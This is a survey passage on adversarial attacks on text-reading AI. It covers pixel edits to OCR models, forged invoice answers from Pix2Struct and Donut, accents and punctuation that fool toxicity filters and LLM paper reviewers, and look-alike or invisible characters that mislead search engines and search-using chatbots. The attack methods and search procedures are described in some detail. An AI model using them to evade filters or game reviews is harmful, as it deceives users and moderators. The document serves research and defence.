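In the main test, no pixel could change by more than 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range. None of the nine completed English pages reached the threshold for success, a similarity of 0.05 or less. Two texts that different have almost nothing in common, so an attack could remove the one word a searcher needs and still count as a failure. The targeted attacks on Chinese pages did not change the output at all.

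Sun and colleagues saw more severe failures on DeepSeek-OCR's official demonstration pages, which they left out of the count. On one page, the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model kept repeating a passage and printed parts of its instructions. The similarity fell to 0.057, or about 1,000 matching characters. On another, the phrase they tried to plant never appeared, but the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters, so an index built from it would miss most of the page.

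It is unclear how much of this damage the attack caused. Sun and colleagues had not yet finished comparing the attack with random noise, blurring and ordinary JPEG compression, or checked how much the output varies when the same clean page is submitted repeatedly. DeepSeek-OCR can also fail without an attacker. When Liang and colleagues fitted a story of about 3,500 tokens into one image, the model began repeating phrases, and at 8,500 tokens it produced only HTML tags. Gardella and colleagues saw other models fall into similar loops on ordinary archive pages, often at long rows of dots.

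This experiment did not produce controlled word swaps like those in the 2018 attack on Tesseract. But Song and Shmatikov had Tesseract's parameters for that attack, while Sun and colleagues did not use DeepSeek-OCR's parameters, although they are public.

### Forged answers about an invoice

Some models answer questions directly from an image of a document without transcribing it first. A company might use one to find the amount due on each incoming invoice. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) made two such models, Pix2Struct and Donut, give answers that an attacker had chosen.

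They used 1,000 documents from a collection of real invoices, with five questions for each. They had white-box access and knew the exact question. Knowing the question is plausible if a company asks the same one every time. As in the attack on Tesseract, they adjusted the pixels to make the wrong output more probable.

The usual training loss stopped improving before Donut gave the attacker's planned answer, so the researchers wrote another. For each token of that answer, the new loss measures how far the token's score is below the highest score. If the model gives its preferred token a score of 9 and the attacker's token a score of 6, the loss for that token is 3. The loss drops to zero once the attacker's token has the highest score, and the search can then work on the remaining tokens.

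When the attack on a single question could change any part of the page, it succeeded nearly every time on Pix2Struct and just under 80 per cent of the time on Donut. Donut required a larger change, up to 32/255 per pixel instead of 8/255. The answers to the other questions mostly stayed the same.

They also confined the changes to a square in the bottom-right corner, with sides 15 per cent as long as the page's shorter edge, or about 3 centimetres on letter-sized paper. Pixel values there could change by up to 96 out of 255, enough to leave a visible patch, though people might take it for part of a stamp or logo. Pix2Struct still gave the planned answer almost every time, but Donut did so less than 20 per cent of the time.

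A patch in the corner of a page can change these models' answer to a question about text elsewhere on the page, whereas with Tesseract, an attacker has to alter the line that contains the target word. Someone who checks an invoice altered this way will find the correct amount and no sign of tampering near it.

Controlling several answers at once was harder. The attack almost never succeeded against Donut with even two questions. Edits made for one set of questions also didn't work for other sets, so a company could probably defeat this version of the attack by rewording its question.

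The planned answers were fixed phrases such as "No Answer", "Unclear" and "Retry". Pintore and colleagues say the method extends to any text, including false amounts, which they did not test. A company that also runs ordinary OCR could check whether the answer appears in the extracted text. That would catch "Retry", but not an answer that gives the subtotal instead of the total.

Both models are small and were not very accurate on these invoices even without an attack. Pix2Struct scored 51 and Donut 41 on a scale where 100 means every answer matches. Pintore and colleagues loaded the saved images into unmodified copies of the models, so the edits survive being stored in a file. They did not print the invoices or try the images on other models.

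### Errors passed on by separate OCR

Many business systems still run OCR first and give its output to another model, which picks out fields such as a name or total. Companies value this arrangement because it is traceable, according to *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen Tien and Le, 2025). The OCR software records a box around each piece of text, so an auditor can see where a figure came from.

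The second model uses these boxes as well as the words, which gives an attacker more to change. Nguyen Tien and Le moved or resized the boxes, moved the pixels inside them, and altered the text. The area shared by each new box and the old one had to be at least 60% of the total area the two covered. A box moved sideways by a quarter of its width just meets this limit, because the shared area is three-quarters of a box and the total is one and a quarter.

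The table shows how much the attacks lowered the F1 score of LayoutLMv3, a widely used model for this task. F1 combines the share of fields that the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

| What the attacker changes | FUNSD (forms) | CORD (receipts) | SROIE (receipts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 13.3 points | 4.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Text, 10% of characters | 7.3 points | 7.1 points | 20.8 points |
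| Boxes and text | 22.8 points | 11.8 points | 26.1 points |
| Boxes, pixels and text | 29.2 points | 18.4 points | 28.2 points |

The attacker used the model's gradients to choose the new boxes, but on forms this made little difference when the text and pixels also changed. Random box movements then lowered the score by 28.9 points, compared with the 29.2 in the table. Gradients helped more when only the boxes moved, lowering the score by 13.3 points, compared with 7.9 for random movements.

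On DocVQA, which tests question answering about documents, random changes to the text lowered LayoutLMv3's score by 34.5 points, while random changes to the bounding boxes lowered it by only 0.1. Adding accents and similar marks to letters lowered scores by 16.8 points on forms and 22.4 on one set of receipts, more than replacing characters at random did.

These experiments altered the OCR output directly, so they show the effects of such errors but not how an attacker who controls only the paper document could cause them.

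### Training models to read what is there

One way to reduce silent corrections is to make the model keep more detail from the picture. Liu and colleagues trained MonkeyOCRv2's image encoder to reconstruct the page's pixels as well as help produce its text. This raised accuracy on scrambled text from 55 to 72 per cent at the lowest resolution. On CHAOS-Bench, the share of altered words that the smaller version copied correctly rose only from 12.1 to 14.7 per cent.

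Another approach uses a second model as a teacher, but the teacher may also favor likely words over the ones on the page. In one example from *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, the teacher correctly discouraged the student from changing an altered word back to its ordinary spelling. In two others, it discouraged the student from copying altered words correctly.

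*ArmorOCR* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with text that people can read but models often misread or overlook. Its test set, AdvSpot, has 383 images in 13 categories, each with at least one question whose answer is text in the image. Two people had to agree on what the text was. In most of the images, the alterations are obvious and nobody computed them to fool a particular model, so these images are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense.

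The table gives the share of questions answered correctly. ArmorOCR is Qwen3-VL-8B after further training by Cao and colleagues.

| Kind of text | GPT-5.6-sol | Gemini-3.6-Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B | ArmorOCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, glare and other camera faults | 23% | 73% | 40% | 43% |
| Compression and other processing faults | 33% | 80% | 53% | 60% |
| Rotated | 40% | 66% | 49% | 54% |
| Mirrored | 20% | 23% | 20% | 47% |
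| Tiny | 51% | 77% | 60% | 57% |
| Stylised letters | 37% | 63% | 30% | 27% |
| Unusual handwriting | 40% | 67% | 37% | 47% |
| Letters built from symbols | 3% | 9% | 0% | 69% |
| Letters built from dots | 10% | 40% | 23% | 63% |
| Letters built from lines | 3% | 17% | 3% | 54% |
| Blended into an AI-generated picture | 0% | 9% | 6% | 83% |
| Low contrast | 37% | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Pattern printed over the text | 3% | 33% | 27% | 67% |
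| All | 23% | 48% | 30% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues confirmed in a separate test that the alterations cause most of the errors. They made 500 pairs of images, each pairing an ordinary image with an altered one that had the same text in the same place. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 99.4 per cent of the questions correctly on the ordinary images and 25.8 per cent on the altered ones. With mirrored text, it nearly always found the right place but read only 2 per cent of the words correctly.

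Changing the view of an image can make hidden text readable, and the training uses this. Shrinking a picture may bring out letters that blend into the scenery, and flipping it corrects mirrored text. In the first stage, a teacher copy of the model receives a helpful view of each image along with the correct text. The student receives only the original image and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. Training on 50,000 artificial examples this way raised the AdvSpot score from 30 to 47 per cent. The second stage rewards the model for locating text, reading it and answering questions about it. After 70,000 examples, the score reached 57 per cent.

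Nearly all the improvement came from mirrored text, patterns, pictures and letters built from other shapes. The scores for tiny, stylised and low-contrast text each fell by one correct answer, so the training made no real difference there. This limits the training's value for scanned documents, where small or pale print is much more common than letters made of dots. The gain on printed patterns is more relevant because a pattern over text resembles a watermark.

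The improvement also extends beyond the patterns used in training. On 400 images made with different tools or settings, accuracy rose from 7.5 to 59.3 per cent. On SmuggleBench, a collection by other researchers, it rose only from 13.3 to 17.1 per cent. Gemini-3-Flash scored 18.4 per cent there without special training.

Cao and colleagues report that ArmorOCR performed about as well as the original model on three tests of ordinary OCR, though they added no ordinary OCR examples to its training. Song and Shmatikov had worried that adversarial training would make OCR confuse similar words such as "hire" and "fire". These results don't suggest that it did, but ArmorOCR was trained on visible alterations and was not taught to ignore tiny differences between letters.

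GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.6-Flash were among the newest models in the comparison, but both are older than the strongest public models of December 2026. GPT-5.6-sol scored lower overall than GPT-5.1, which got 26.5 per cent, while Gemini-3.6-Flash scored slightly higher than Gemini-3-Flash, which got 45.2 per cent. Cao and colleagues also did not attack ArmorOCR with pixel changes computed for it, the kind of attack that worked on Tesseract, Pix2Struct and Donut.

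## Accents, dots and punctuation added to letters: TrOCR, 2023

OCR can also serve as a defence. Someone might post an insult online with a zero-width character in the middle of it, or with a Cyrillic homoglyph in place of a Latin letter. People can still read the insult, but a filter that works on the stored characters no longer detects it. The website can respond by drawing the comment as an image, running OCR on the image and passing the resulting text to the filter. The zero-width character is invisible in the image and the homoglyph looks like a Latin letter, so OCR should omit the first and read the second as Latin. Four researchers, including Nicholas Boucher of the University of Cambridge, had earlier recommended this as a catch-all defence against hidden characters.

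Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, showed that an attacker can fool text recognition by changing how the text looks when it is displayed. They used combining diacritical marks, which are Unicode characters that add an accent, dot or stroke to the preceding letter. Common accented letters such as "é" have their own code points, but a combining mark works on any letter, so a writer can put a ring over a "c" or a dot under an "r". Unlike zero-width characters, these marks are visible in the image of the text.

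Researchers had already used accents to fool language models. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) credit a 2019 paper by Eger and others with a method that adds accents to stored text. Boucher and colleagues instead chose marks for their effect on a model that reads text from images.

### Searching for the most harmful marks

This attacker can only add marks that the font can draw, whereas Song and Shmatikov could change individual pixels. Boucher and colleagues used 73 marks available in Arial Unicode. Even with this limit, there are about 2,900 ways to add one mark to a 40-character sentence and nearly two quadrillion ways to add five.

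They searched with differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidates by mixing them. Each candidate is a list of up to five pairs, and each pair gives a mark and a position in the text. The program starts with 32 random lists. To challenge one of them, it picks three others, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and calculates

$$v = a + F(b - c)$$

where $F$ is a random number between 0.5 and 1. (The printed formula subtracts $b$ from itself, which would leave $a$ unchanged and is presumably a misprint.)

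For example, in the sentence "Rents will increase in May", with the marks numbered from 0 in Unicode order, $a$ might have mark 10, a ring, after the 14th character, the "c" of "increase". If $b$ has mark 30 at position 19, $c$ has mark 20 at position 15, and $F$ is 0.5, the new pair is mark 10 + 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 15 at position 14 + 0.5 × (19 − 15) = 16. The ring over the "c" becomes a double grave accent over the "e" two letters later.

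Each pair in the challenged list has a 70 per cent chance of taking its new value, and at least one always does. The program then draws the sentence with the new marks and runs the model on the image. If the new list does more harm than the old one, the program replaces the old list with it. After ten rounds, the program returns the most harmful list. The whole search takes 32 + 10 × 32 = 352 queries if the program stores earlier scores.

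Calculating with positions makes some sense, because nearby positions are often in the same word. It makes less sense for marks, because Unicode doesn't number them by shape. For the mark in each pair, the search is probably little better than guessing at random and keeping the best guesses.

The method needs only black-box access. It uses the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct class, or the output text of an OCR or translation model.

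### Results with up to five marks

The first target was TrOCR, a Microsoft model that encodes the image of a line and writes out the text token by token, much as larger generative models do for whole pages. Boucher and colleagues tested it on short, grammatical English sentences, with 500 adversarial examples for each number of marks allowed. The output matched the input almost perfectly when no marks were added, but was on average 12 edits away from it when up to five were allowed.

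Five of those edits could be marks that TrOCR left out. Its output must still have been at least seven edits from the clean sentence on average, so it also misread letters. Boucher and colleagues conclude that TrOCR neither removes the marks nor recognises them as accents.

They also attacked four systems that perform tasks on the text. The first two in the table apply the defence, so TrOCR rereads the drawn text before another model processes it. The third translates directly from the image.

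| System | Measure | No marks | Up to five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity filter after TrOCR | Correct classifications | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| English to French translation after TrOCR | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| German to English translation from the image | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question answering with CANINE | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

The chrF score compares short runs of characters in a translation with those in a reference translation, and a perfect match scores 100. For question answering, F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

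Two marks were enough to lower the toxicity filter's accuracy below 50 per cent, which is worse than chance. Accuracy can fall that far because the search pushes each comment towards the wrong class, whether the comment is toxic or harmless.

The steepest drop in performance was in question answering, with CANINE, a Google model that takes code points as input instead of images. This result shows that the marks also harm a model designed to handle unfamiliar characters, but it is not evidence about OCR.

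Boucher and colleagues give no results for randomly placed marks, so the table doesn't show how much of the damage came from the search and how much any five accents would have caused. They ran all the models on their own machines, not through the companies' live services. They suggest that the marks would also work on printed documents in legal cases, but they did not print or scan any.

### Could people still read the text?

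Boucher and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and discarded six poor-quality responses. The remaining 194 people retyped short marked sentences, leaving out the marks. The survey had five sentences, such as "An evil thought struck Dave", but the paper gives results for only three. Between 93.3 and 97.9 per cent of people retyped those three correctly. In most mistakes, people swapped a marked word for a similar one, such as "tube" for "tub".

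The same people also judged whether 12 marked comments were toxic. At least 93 per cent judged each comment correctly, except for a complaint about a band, which 80.4 per cent judged correctly. The marks on that complaint are hard to see, so people probably read it correctly but disagreed about whether it was toxic.

These results support the fairly narrow claim that people can work out short marked sentences when they try. The researchers hand-picked six comments that the filter got right and six that it got wrong. Participants did not read the same sentences without marks for comparison. The researchers also told them to leave out the marks when retyping, so nobody had to decide whether the marks were suspicious. Someone reading a contract with a stray accent on every few words would probably understand it but wonder why the marks were there.

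Counting the marks is a poor way to predict whether longer texts would remain readable. Seth and colleagues collected 30,320 judgements on altered versions of 7,600 English words, asking people which of two versions, if either, was easier to read. A simple statistical model given only the number of changed letters and how far each substitute was from the original agreed with the researchers' own judgements 56.7 per cent of the time. A version of TrOCR trained on people's answers predicted with 86 per cent accuracy which of two versions people preferred. An attacker could use such a model to discard unreadable candidates when choosing how to alter a text, although it was trained only on single words without context.

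### Deleting the marks

To defend stored text, Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting every code point from U+0300 to U+036F before drawing the text. That range contains all 73 marks in their experiments, so the deletion exactly undoes all of those attacks without retraining a model.

Their claim that the rule fully prevents this kind of attack is too strong. Its range has 112 code points, but the paper counts 256 combining marks in Unicode, across five charts. An attacker could try the others if the font can draw them. The rule also misses a letter such as "é" when the file stores it as a single code point. A program can first use a standard Unicode conversion to split such letters into a base letter and an accent, but this leaves some letters whole, including the Polish "ł" and the Danish "ø".

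This defence can't work on printed text, because a printed "r" with a dot under it has no separate code point to delete. Deleting accents from the OCR output would help if the software had read the letter as an "r" with a dot, but TrOCR tended to output something else. Erasing small specks from the scan would also remove the dots over "i" and "j" and any genuine accents.

Genuine accents distinguish words in many languages. In German, "schon" means "already" and "schön" means "beautiful". In Vietnamese, "ma" can mean "ghost", "mother", "but", "tomb", "horse" or "rice seedling", depending on which mark it has, if any. Removing accents does little harm in a filter for English comments but much more in a translation system. Removing every combining character in Unicode would be worse, as it would strip most of the written vowels from Hindi.

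A search system can avoid some of this harm by keeping the original text for display and indexing a second copy without accents. A search for "schön" would then also return documents containing "schon", which many searchers would accept. The index would still lack the right word if OCR had misread the letter under the accent.

Tests of OCR on altered text don't always measure accents either. *Reading or Guessing?* leaves diacritics out of the character error rate in its comparison of altered pages in Ancient Greek, which uses many accents. A model could misread every accent on those pages without raising its error rate.

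### Training on altered text

For systems that can't delete accents, Boucher and colleagues recommend adversarial training, but they did not test it. They warn that a model trained to ignore marks may still give confident readings of letters that people can no longer make out. In German or Vietnamese, the model would also have to learn which marks to ignore, and an attacker's mark may be identical to a genuine one. In *TopoReformer*, Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025) add that existing OCR defences, including adversarial training, often work for only one model and reduce accuracy on clean text.

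Training works very well in one related case. In *BitAbuse*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 262,258 emails that people reported between 2017 and 2022 to a website about Bitcoin fraud. They then extracted 26,591 sentences in which the senders had replaced letters, mainly vowels, with accented or look-alike characters to get past spam filters. The researchers also altered clean sentences automatically and compared five ways of restoring the ordinary spelling. The table gives the share of words that came out right.

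| Method | Real emails | Artificial changes |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up each character in a list of look-alikes | 55.2% | 33.7% |
| OCR on each character | 65.3% | 31.8% |
| Spell checker | 89.1% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7% | 50.3% |
| BERT model trained on altered text | 99.8% | 95.3% |

The second row directly tests rereading as a defence. Rereading did badly on text that real criminals had written, partly because this OCR read each character alone. In one example it produced "i hqva stqrtad tracking", where a program that used the neighbouring letters could probably have recovered "have started". The spell checker, which uses the rest of the word, did much better.

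The trained model may owe some of its lead to test sentences that closely resembled its training sentences, since fraudsters often send near-copies of the same email. The model also works on code points, so it can clean up an email, but it can help with a scanned letter only if the OCR software transcribes the accented characters accurately.

### Newer models that read the drawn text

Nobody seems to have repeated Boucher and colleagues' search on a current OCR model. The closest recent experiments use random or fixed changes, which models withstand more easily than marks chosen to cause errors.

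In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared a language model that takes in stored text with a version trained to read the same text as an image. They replaced 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the letters in exam questions with accented look-alikes such as "â" and "ĉ". The image version lost less accuracy at every level, which supports the idea behind rereading. But it also had less accuracy to lose, because it scored 52.5 per cent on clean questions, compared with 61.9 per cent for the text version, and guessing among the four choices gives 25 per cent.

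Drawing the text as an image first does not reliably help large current models. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave altered Chinese posts to 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and asked whether each post was harmful. One kind of change splits a character into its parts, such as 加 into 力 and 口. The other uses similar shapes from another script, such as the Japanese カ and ロ. Two people who saw the altered characters without context identified 99 per cent of them.

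The table gives the share of originally correct judgements that stayed correct after the change. The image column covers the ten models that accept images.

| Change | Given as text | Given as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Characters split into parts | 83.6% | 78.1% |
| Shapes from another script | 76.2% | 80.7% |

Giving the models the text as an image helped when the code points were misleading but the shapes were nearly right. It hurt when the parts were ordinary Chinese characters, which a model can combine from text without having to recognise them in an image. Warning the models that the text might contain altered characters raised these scores by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. The scores also reflect judgement as well as reading, since a model can read a post perfectly and still classify it wrongly.

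*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* measures reading more directly, using English pages with look-alike letters substituted in about 8 per cent of words. The substitutions raised the word error rate by 0.7 percentage points for Tesseract, 0.2 for Gemini-3-Flash, 2.0 for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.8 for InternVL3.5-4B. A newer model is therefore not necessarily safer for rereading. Altering some words can also cause errors in others. When the researchers scrambled letters inside about 7 per cent of words, Qwen3-VL-4B made 7.3 times as many errors on the unchanged words.

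All these changes use whole letters, not marks. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) comes closer to altering the ink itself by cutting or overlapping text in ways that people can still read. Vision-language models that read clean text almost perfectly did much worse on this text. Current models are probably not immune to well-chosen accents, but how many marks they would withstand is unknown.

### Apostrophes and hyphens inside words

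Ordinary punctuation can also disrupt software. In *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*, Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) inserted apostrophes and hyphens into words, turning "without" into "withou't". They tested six models and five datasets across three tasks: classifying texts, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and question answering. The models classify stored text, and the experiments involved no images or OCR.

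The main method first deletes each word in turn to find which ones matter most to the classifier. It then works through the words in order of importance, trying a symbol at each position inside the word and keeping the most harmful version, and stops when the classifier's answer changes. This works because models such as BERT divide unfamiliar words into fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and a misplaced apostrophe produces different fragments. On film reviews, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 83.8 to 17.4 per cent. It changed about 18 per cent of the words in a review and took about 75 queries.

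To measure how much the symbols slow people down, Formento and colleagues adapted a standard test in which people read a list of words aloud. Each possible place in a chosen word had an 80 per cent chance of getting a symbol.

| Inserted characters | Words per minute | Words misread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 0% |
| Apostrophes | 63 | 1.4% |
| Many kinds of punctuation | 33 | 6.2% |
| Letters | 7 | 71.4% |

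The two people tested read words with inserted apostrophes about nine times as fast as words with extra letters, but more than a quarter slower than unaltered words. With only two readers, the exact speeds are unreliable, but the differences between the kinds of insertion are large enough to be believable. Formento and colleagues also acknowledge that readers easily notice the symbols.

Such symbols could make an exact search miss a printed page even if the OCR makes no errors. If the software correctly reads "withou't", the index stores that string, or the fragments "withou" and "t", and a search for "without" misses it. Formento and colleagues did not test this. The symbols would look like typing errors to anyone who opened the page.

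Removing all punctuation as a defense lowered BERT's accuracy on clean reviews by 2.6 percentage points, or by 0.6 when the researchers also retrained the model on text without punctuation. Removing only the symbols inside words lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, but an attacker can get around that rule by adding a space next to the symbol. In a search index, removing apostrophes would also turn "she'll" into "shell" and "we're" into "were".

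Rejecting text that failed a grammar check helped more than adversarial training. With the grammar check, accuracy under attack was about 66 per cent for both apostrophes and hyphens. Adversarial training raised accuracy only from 17.0 to 23.4 per cent for apostrophes and from 29.4 to 36.8 per cent for hyphens.

*Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later used the punctuation attack on language models that review scientific papers. An attack counted as successful if it raised a paper's total score across eight aspects, such as clarity and originality, by at least one point. It succeeded for 87 per cent of papers with GPT-4o and Mistral-Small-3.1, 85 per cent with GPT-4o mini and 77 per cent with Llama-3.3-70B. The average increase ranged from 2.5 to 4.1 points.

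A one-point change is small in a total of eight scores, each on a scale such as 1 to 10. The attack also made about 50 to 70 queries for each paper and kept the version with the highest score. If a model's scores vary slightly whenever the wording changes, the best of 60 versions will usually beat the original even if the punctuation has no particular effect. The success rates therefore probably overstate how much the apostrophes misled the models.

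## Look-alike and invisible characters in search engines: Google, Bing and Elasticsearch, 2023

Changes to a file's stored characters may leave no visible mark, unlike accents and misplaced apostrophes, which a careful reader can notice. Search engines can index the stored characters of web pages directly, without OCR, so nothing turns a Cyrillic look-alike back into the Latin letter.

### Four ways to store the same word

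*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), the earlier paper that recommended rereading text with OCR as a defence, sorted such changes into four kinds. The table shows how each kind could alter the word "increase".

| Kind of change | What the file stores |
|---|---|
| Invisible character | "in", a zero-width space, "crease" |
| Homoglyph | "increase" with the Cyrillic letter U+0441 in place of "c" |
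| Reordering | a control that reverses the display order, then "esaercni" |
| Deletion | "incX", a backspace, "rease" |

Most of these characters have legitimate uses. Zero-width spaces mark where a line may break in languages written without spaces, such as Thai. Two other invisible characters, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, control whether neighbouring letters connect in Persian and several Indian scripts. Direction controls are for documents that mix English with Hebrew or Arabic, which run from right to left. Deletion controls have little reason to be in a finished document. They are also the least practical for an attacker, because most web browsers show some trace of them and copying a passage usually drops the deleted letters.

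Reordering characters can change meaning as well as hide it. In one test, the researchers stored the digits 4321 after a control character that displays them in reverse. The sentence appeared on screen as "Send money to account 1234", but the French translation gave the account as 4321. In another test, they added five letters to an insult, each followed by a backspace, and a filter's estimate of the likelihood that the comment was toxic fell from 96.8 to 8.2 per cent.

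*Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a phishing method from 2018 in which criminals put zero-width characters inside malicious web addresses to get them past the filters in Microsoft's Office 365. The paper lists 24 zero-width characters that an attacker could use.

*Bad Characters* also reports an early result on web search. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results. The same phrase with 250 zero-width joiners added looked identical but returned none. This was a single query with 13 invisible characters for every visible one, so it showed that invisible characters could disrupt a search but not how few were needed.

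The paper separates attacks on the query from attacks on the document. The researchers suggested that a dishonest company could alter words in its financial filings to hide bad news from the search engines used by stock analysts, but they did not test this.

### How "dog" gets two entries in an index

In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) measured how well search engines handle altered pages and queries. Their first example is the word "dog" written with a rare Cyrillic letter that looks like "d", a Greek omicron and an ordinary "g". If pages 1 to 3 contain the normal word and page 4 contains the altered one, an exact-term index lists the two spellings as separate entries that look the same on screen.

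| Term | Code points | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| dog | U+0064, U+006F, U+0067 | 1, 2, 3 |
| ԁοg | U+0501, U+03BF, U+0067 | 4 |

A search for "dog" returns pages 1 to 3, while a search for the altered word, copied from page 4, returns only page 4. Fuzzy matching would help little because the word is so short and the two spellings are two edits apart.

The researchers describe a fraud that uses altered letters. A seller of an unproven drug sets up several fake websites that praise it, with the same altered letters in every mention of its name. Once search engines have indexed the sites, the seller posts the altered name on social media. Anyone who copies that name into a search engine sees only the fake sites and may conclude that everyone agrees the drug works. The fraud depends on people copying long or difficult names, because typing the name brings up the ordinary results.

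Three scores measure how open an engine is to this. Let $x$ be an ordinary query, $x'$ the altered version that looks the same, $u'$ an altered page about the subject, and $S(x)$ the set of results on the first page for $x$. The hiding score is

$$M_h = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u' \in S(x) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so it equals 1 when an ordinary query fails to find the altered page. The surfacing score is 1 when the altered query does find it:

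$$M_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u' \in S(x') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The disruption score is the share of the ordinary results that disappear when someone uses the altered query:

$$M_d = 1 - \frac{|S(x) \cap S(x')|}{|S(x)|}$$

In the "dog" example, page 4 is missing from the ordinary results, so the hiding score is 1. The altered query returns that page, so the surfacing score is also 1. The two sets of results have nothing in common, so the disruption score is 1 − 0/3 = 1. If three of ten ordinary results had also appeared in the altered query's results, it would be 0.7.

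If the engine converts both foreign letters to Latin ones before indexing and searching, both queries return all four pages, and the hiding and disruption scores fall to 0. The surfacing score stays at 1 because the altered query still finds page 4. A high surfacing score is therefore a danger sign only if the hiding score is also high.

### An altered copy of Simple Wikipedia

For the main test, Boucher and colleagues used Simple Wikipedia, an edition in easy English that then had 224,219 articles. They put articles from it on their own website in eight versions, one ordinary and seven altered. Three of the altered versions had an invisible character between every two characters. The fourth replaced each character with a randomly chosen look-alike, or homoglyph. The fifth stored the text backwards after a control character that sets text direction, and the last two used the backspace and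 delete control characters.

The researchers could not make Google or Bing index the site on request, so they used only 100 randomly chosen articles for those two engines. After a year of trying, they still had not got Google to index all the pages. Bing indexed even fewer, although the researchers set up a second copy of the site and combined the results. Elasticsearch is open-source search software that organisations run on their own machines, so the researchers could index every version of every article with it.

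In the hiding test, the researchers searched for an article's ordinary title among pages with one kind of change. An article counted as hidden if it did not appear in the top ten results. Each search on Google and Bing covered at most about 100 articles, so a hidden page had probably failed to match rather than ranked too low. The table shows how far each change raised the hiding score above that of the ordinary pages, which the engines nearly always found.

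| Change | Google | Bing | Elasticsearch 8.5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 98% | 99% |
| Homoglyphs | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Reordering | 100% | 77% | 99% |
| Backspace | 100% | 58% | 99% |
| Delete | 96% | 69% | 99% |

Google matched pages containing the two kinds of joiner almost as well as ordinary pages, but almost never matched the other altered pages. Joiners are common in Persian and Indian text, so Google has a reason to ignore them unrelated to attackers. In *Bad Characters*, however, a query with 250 joiners in one short phrase returned nothing. Google may have changed its engine after the researchers reported the problem, or 250 joiners may have been too many.

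Bing showed no clear defence against any of the changes. Searching for an ordinary title found some of the pages with reordering or deletion controls, but those percentages are rough because so few pages were in the index.

In the surfacing test, the researchers searched for altered titles across all the versions at once. On Google, the score was 58 points higher for homoglyphs and 59 points higher for reordering than for ordinary text, so these altered pages were easier to find. This is probably because, as the researchers suggest, Google treated the ordinary version and the two joiner versions as duplicates and showed only one of them. The homoglyph and reordered versions had no such duplicates. A fraudster would benefit in the same way, because no honest site uses the altered spelling.

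On Bing, altered queries found pages with reordering, non-joiners or zero-width spaces about as often as ordinary queries found ordinary pages, or slightly less often. They found pages with deletion controls much less reliably.

Elasticsearch treated nearly every version of the text as distinct, and altered queries almost always found the matching pages. The exception was the zero-width space, where the surfacing score fell by 98 points. Boucher and colleagues conclude that Elasticsearch ignores zero-width spaces in queries. It may instead treat them as word breaks and split "dog" into the terms "d", "o" and "g", in which case a page on dogs would be lost among thousands of others containing the same three letters. Under either explanation, putting zero-width spaces throughout a page hid it from both ordinary and altered searches.

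These tests altered every character of every page, and randomly chosen homoglyphs can look slightly wrong. An attacker could alter only the words that matter and pick the best look-alikes by hand. The researchers also tried hand-picked homoglyphs on Elasticsearch, which treated those as different terms too.

The researchers told the affected search companies about the problem before publishing. All the results date from 2023, and Google and Bing may have changed how they handle these characters since then.

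### A few characters in an ordinary question

Boucher and colleagues tested smaller changes on the open web by making between one and nine changes, at random positions, to each of 100 yes-or-no questions. On Google, three reordering changes were enough to replace about 90 per cent of the results. Homoglyphs and zero-width spaces did more harm as more were added.

The researchers also tested two chatbots that searched the web, Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard. In a new conversation, they gave each chatbot the title of a Simple Wikipedia article, altered throughout as on the website. They then compared the web pages it cited with those it cited for the ordinary title. The table gives the disruption score for all four systems, again as the increase over the score for unaltered text.

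| Change | Google search, nine changes | Bing search, nine changes | Bing chatbot, whole title | Bard, whole title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 68% | 87% | 23% | 37% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 21% | 61% | 18% | 28% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 86% | 27% | 23% |
| Homoglyphs | 77% | 88% | 93% | 100% |
| Reordering | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Backspace | not tested | not tested | 33% | 40% |
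| Delete | 66% | 90% | 35% | 36% |

Bing's chatbot handled invisible characters far better than Bing's search engine did. The chatbot may have done better because it can work out what a title means and write its own search query in ordinary letters, but the two tests used different inputs. Both chatbots failed almost completely on homoglyphs and reversed text, and their written answers also changed greatly. Both models are long out of date. Much newer models still misjudged some Chinese posts with look-alike characters in Wang and colleagues' tests, so the weakness has probably shrunk but not disappeared.

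Bing apparently split the words in reordered questions into single letters and then found pages made of single letters. A damaged NASA document on aerosols turned up for 59 different questions. Several other frequent results had titles with spaces between the letters, like "r e l a t i o n s h i p". The researchers did not check whether any of the pages belonged to a real deception campaign.

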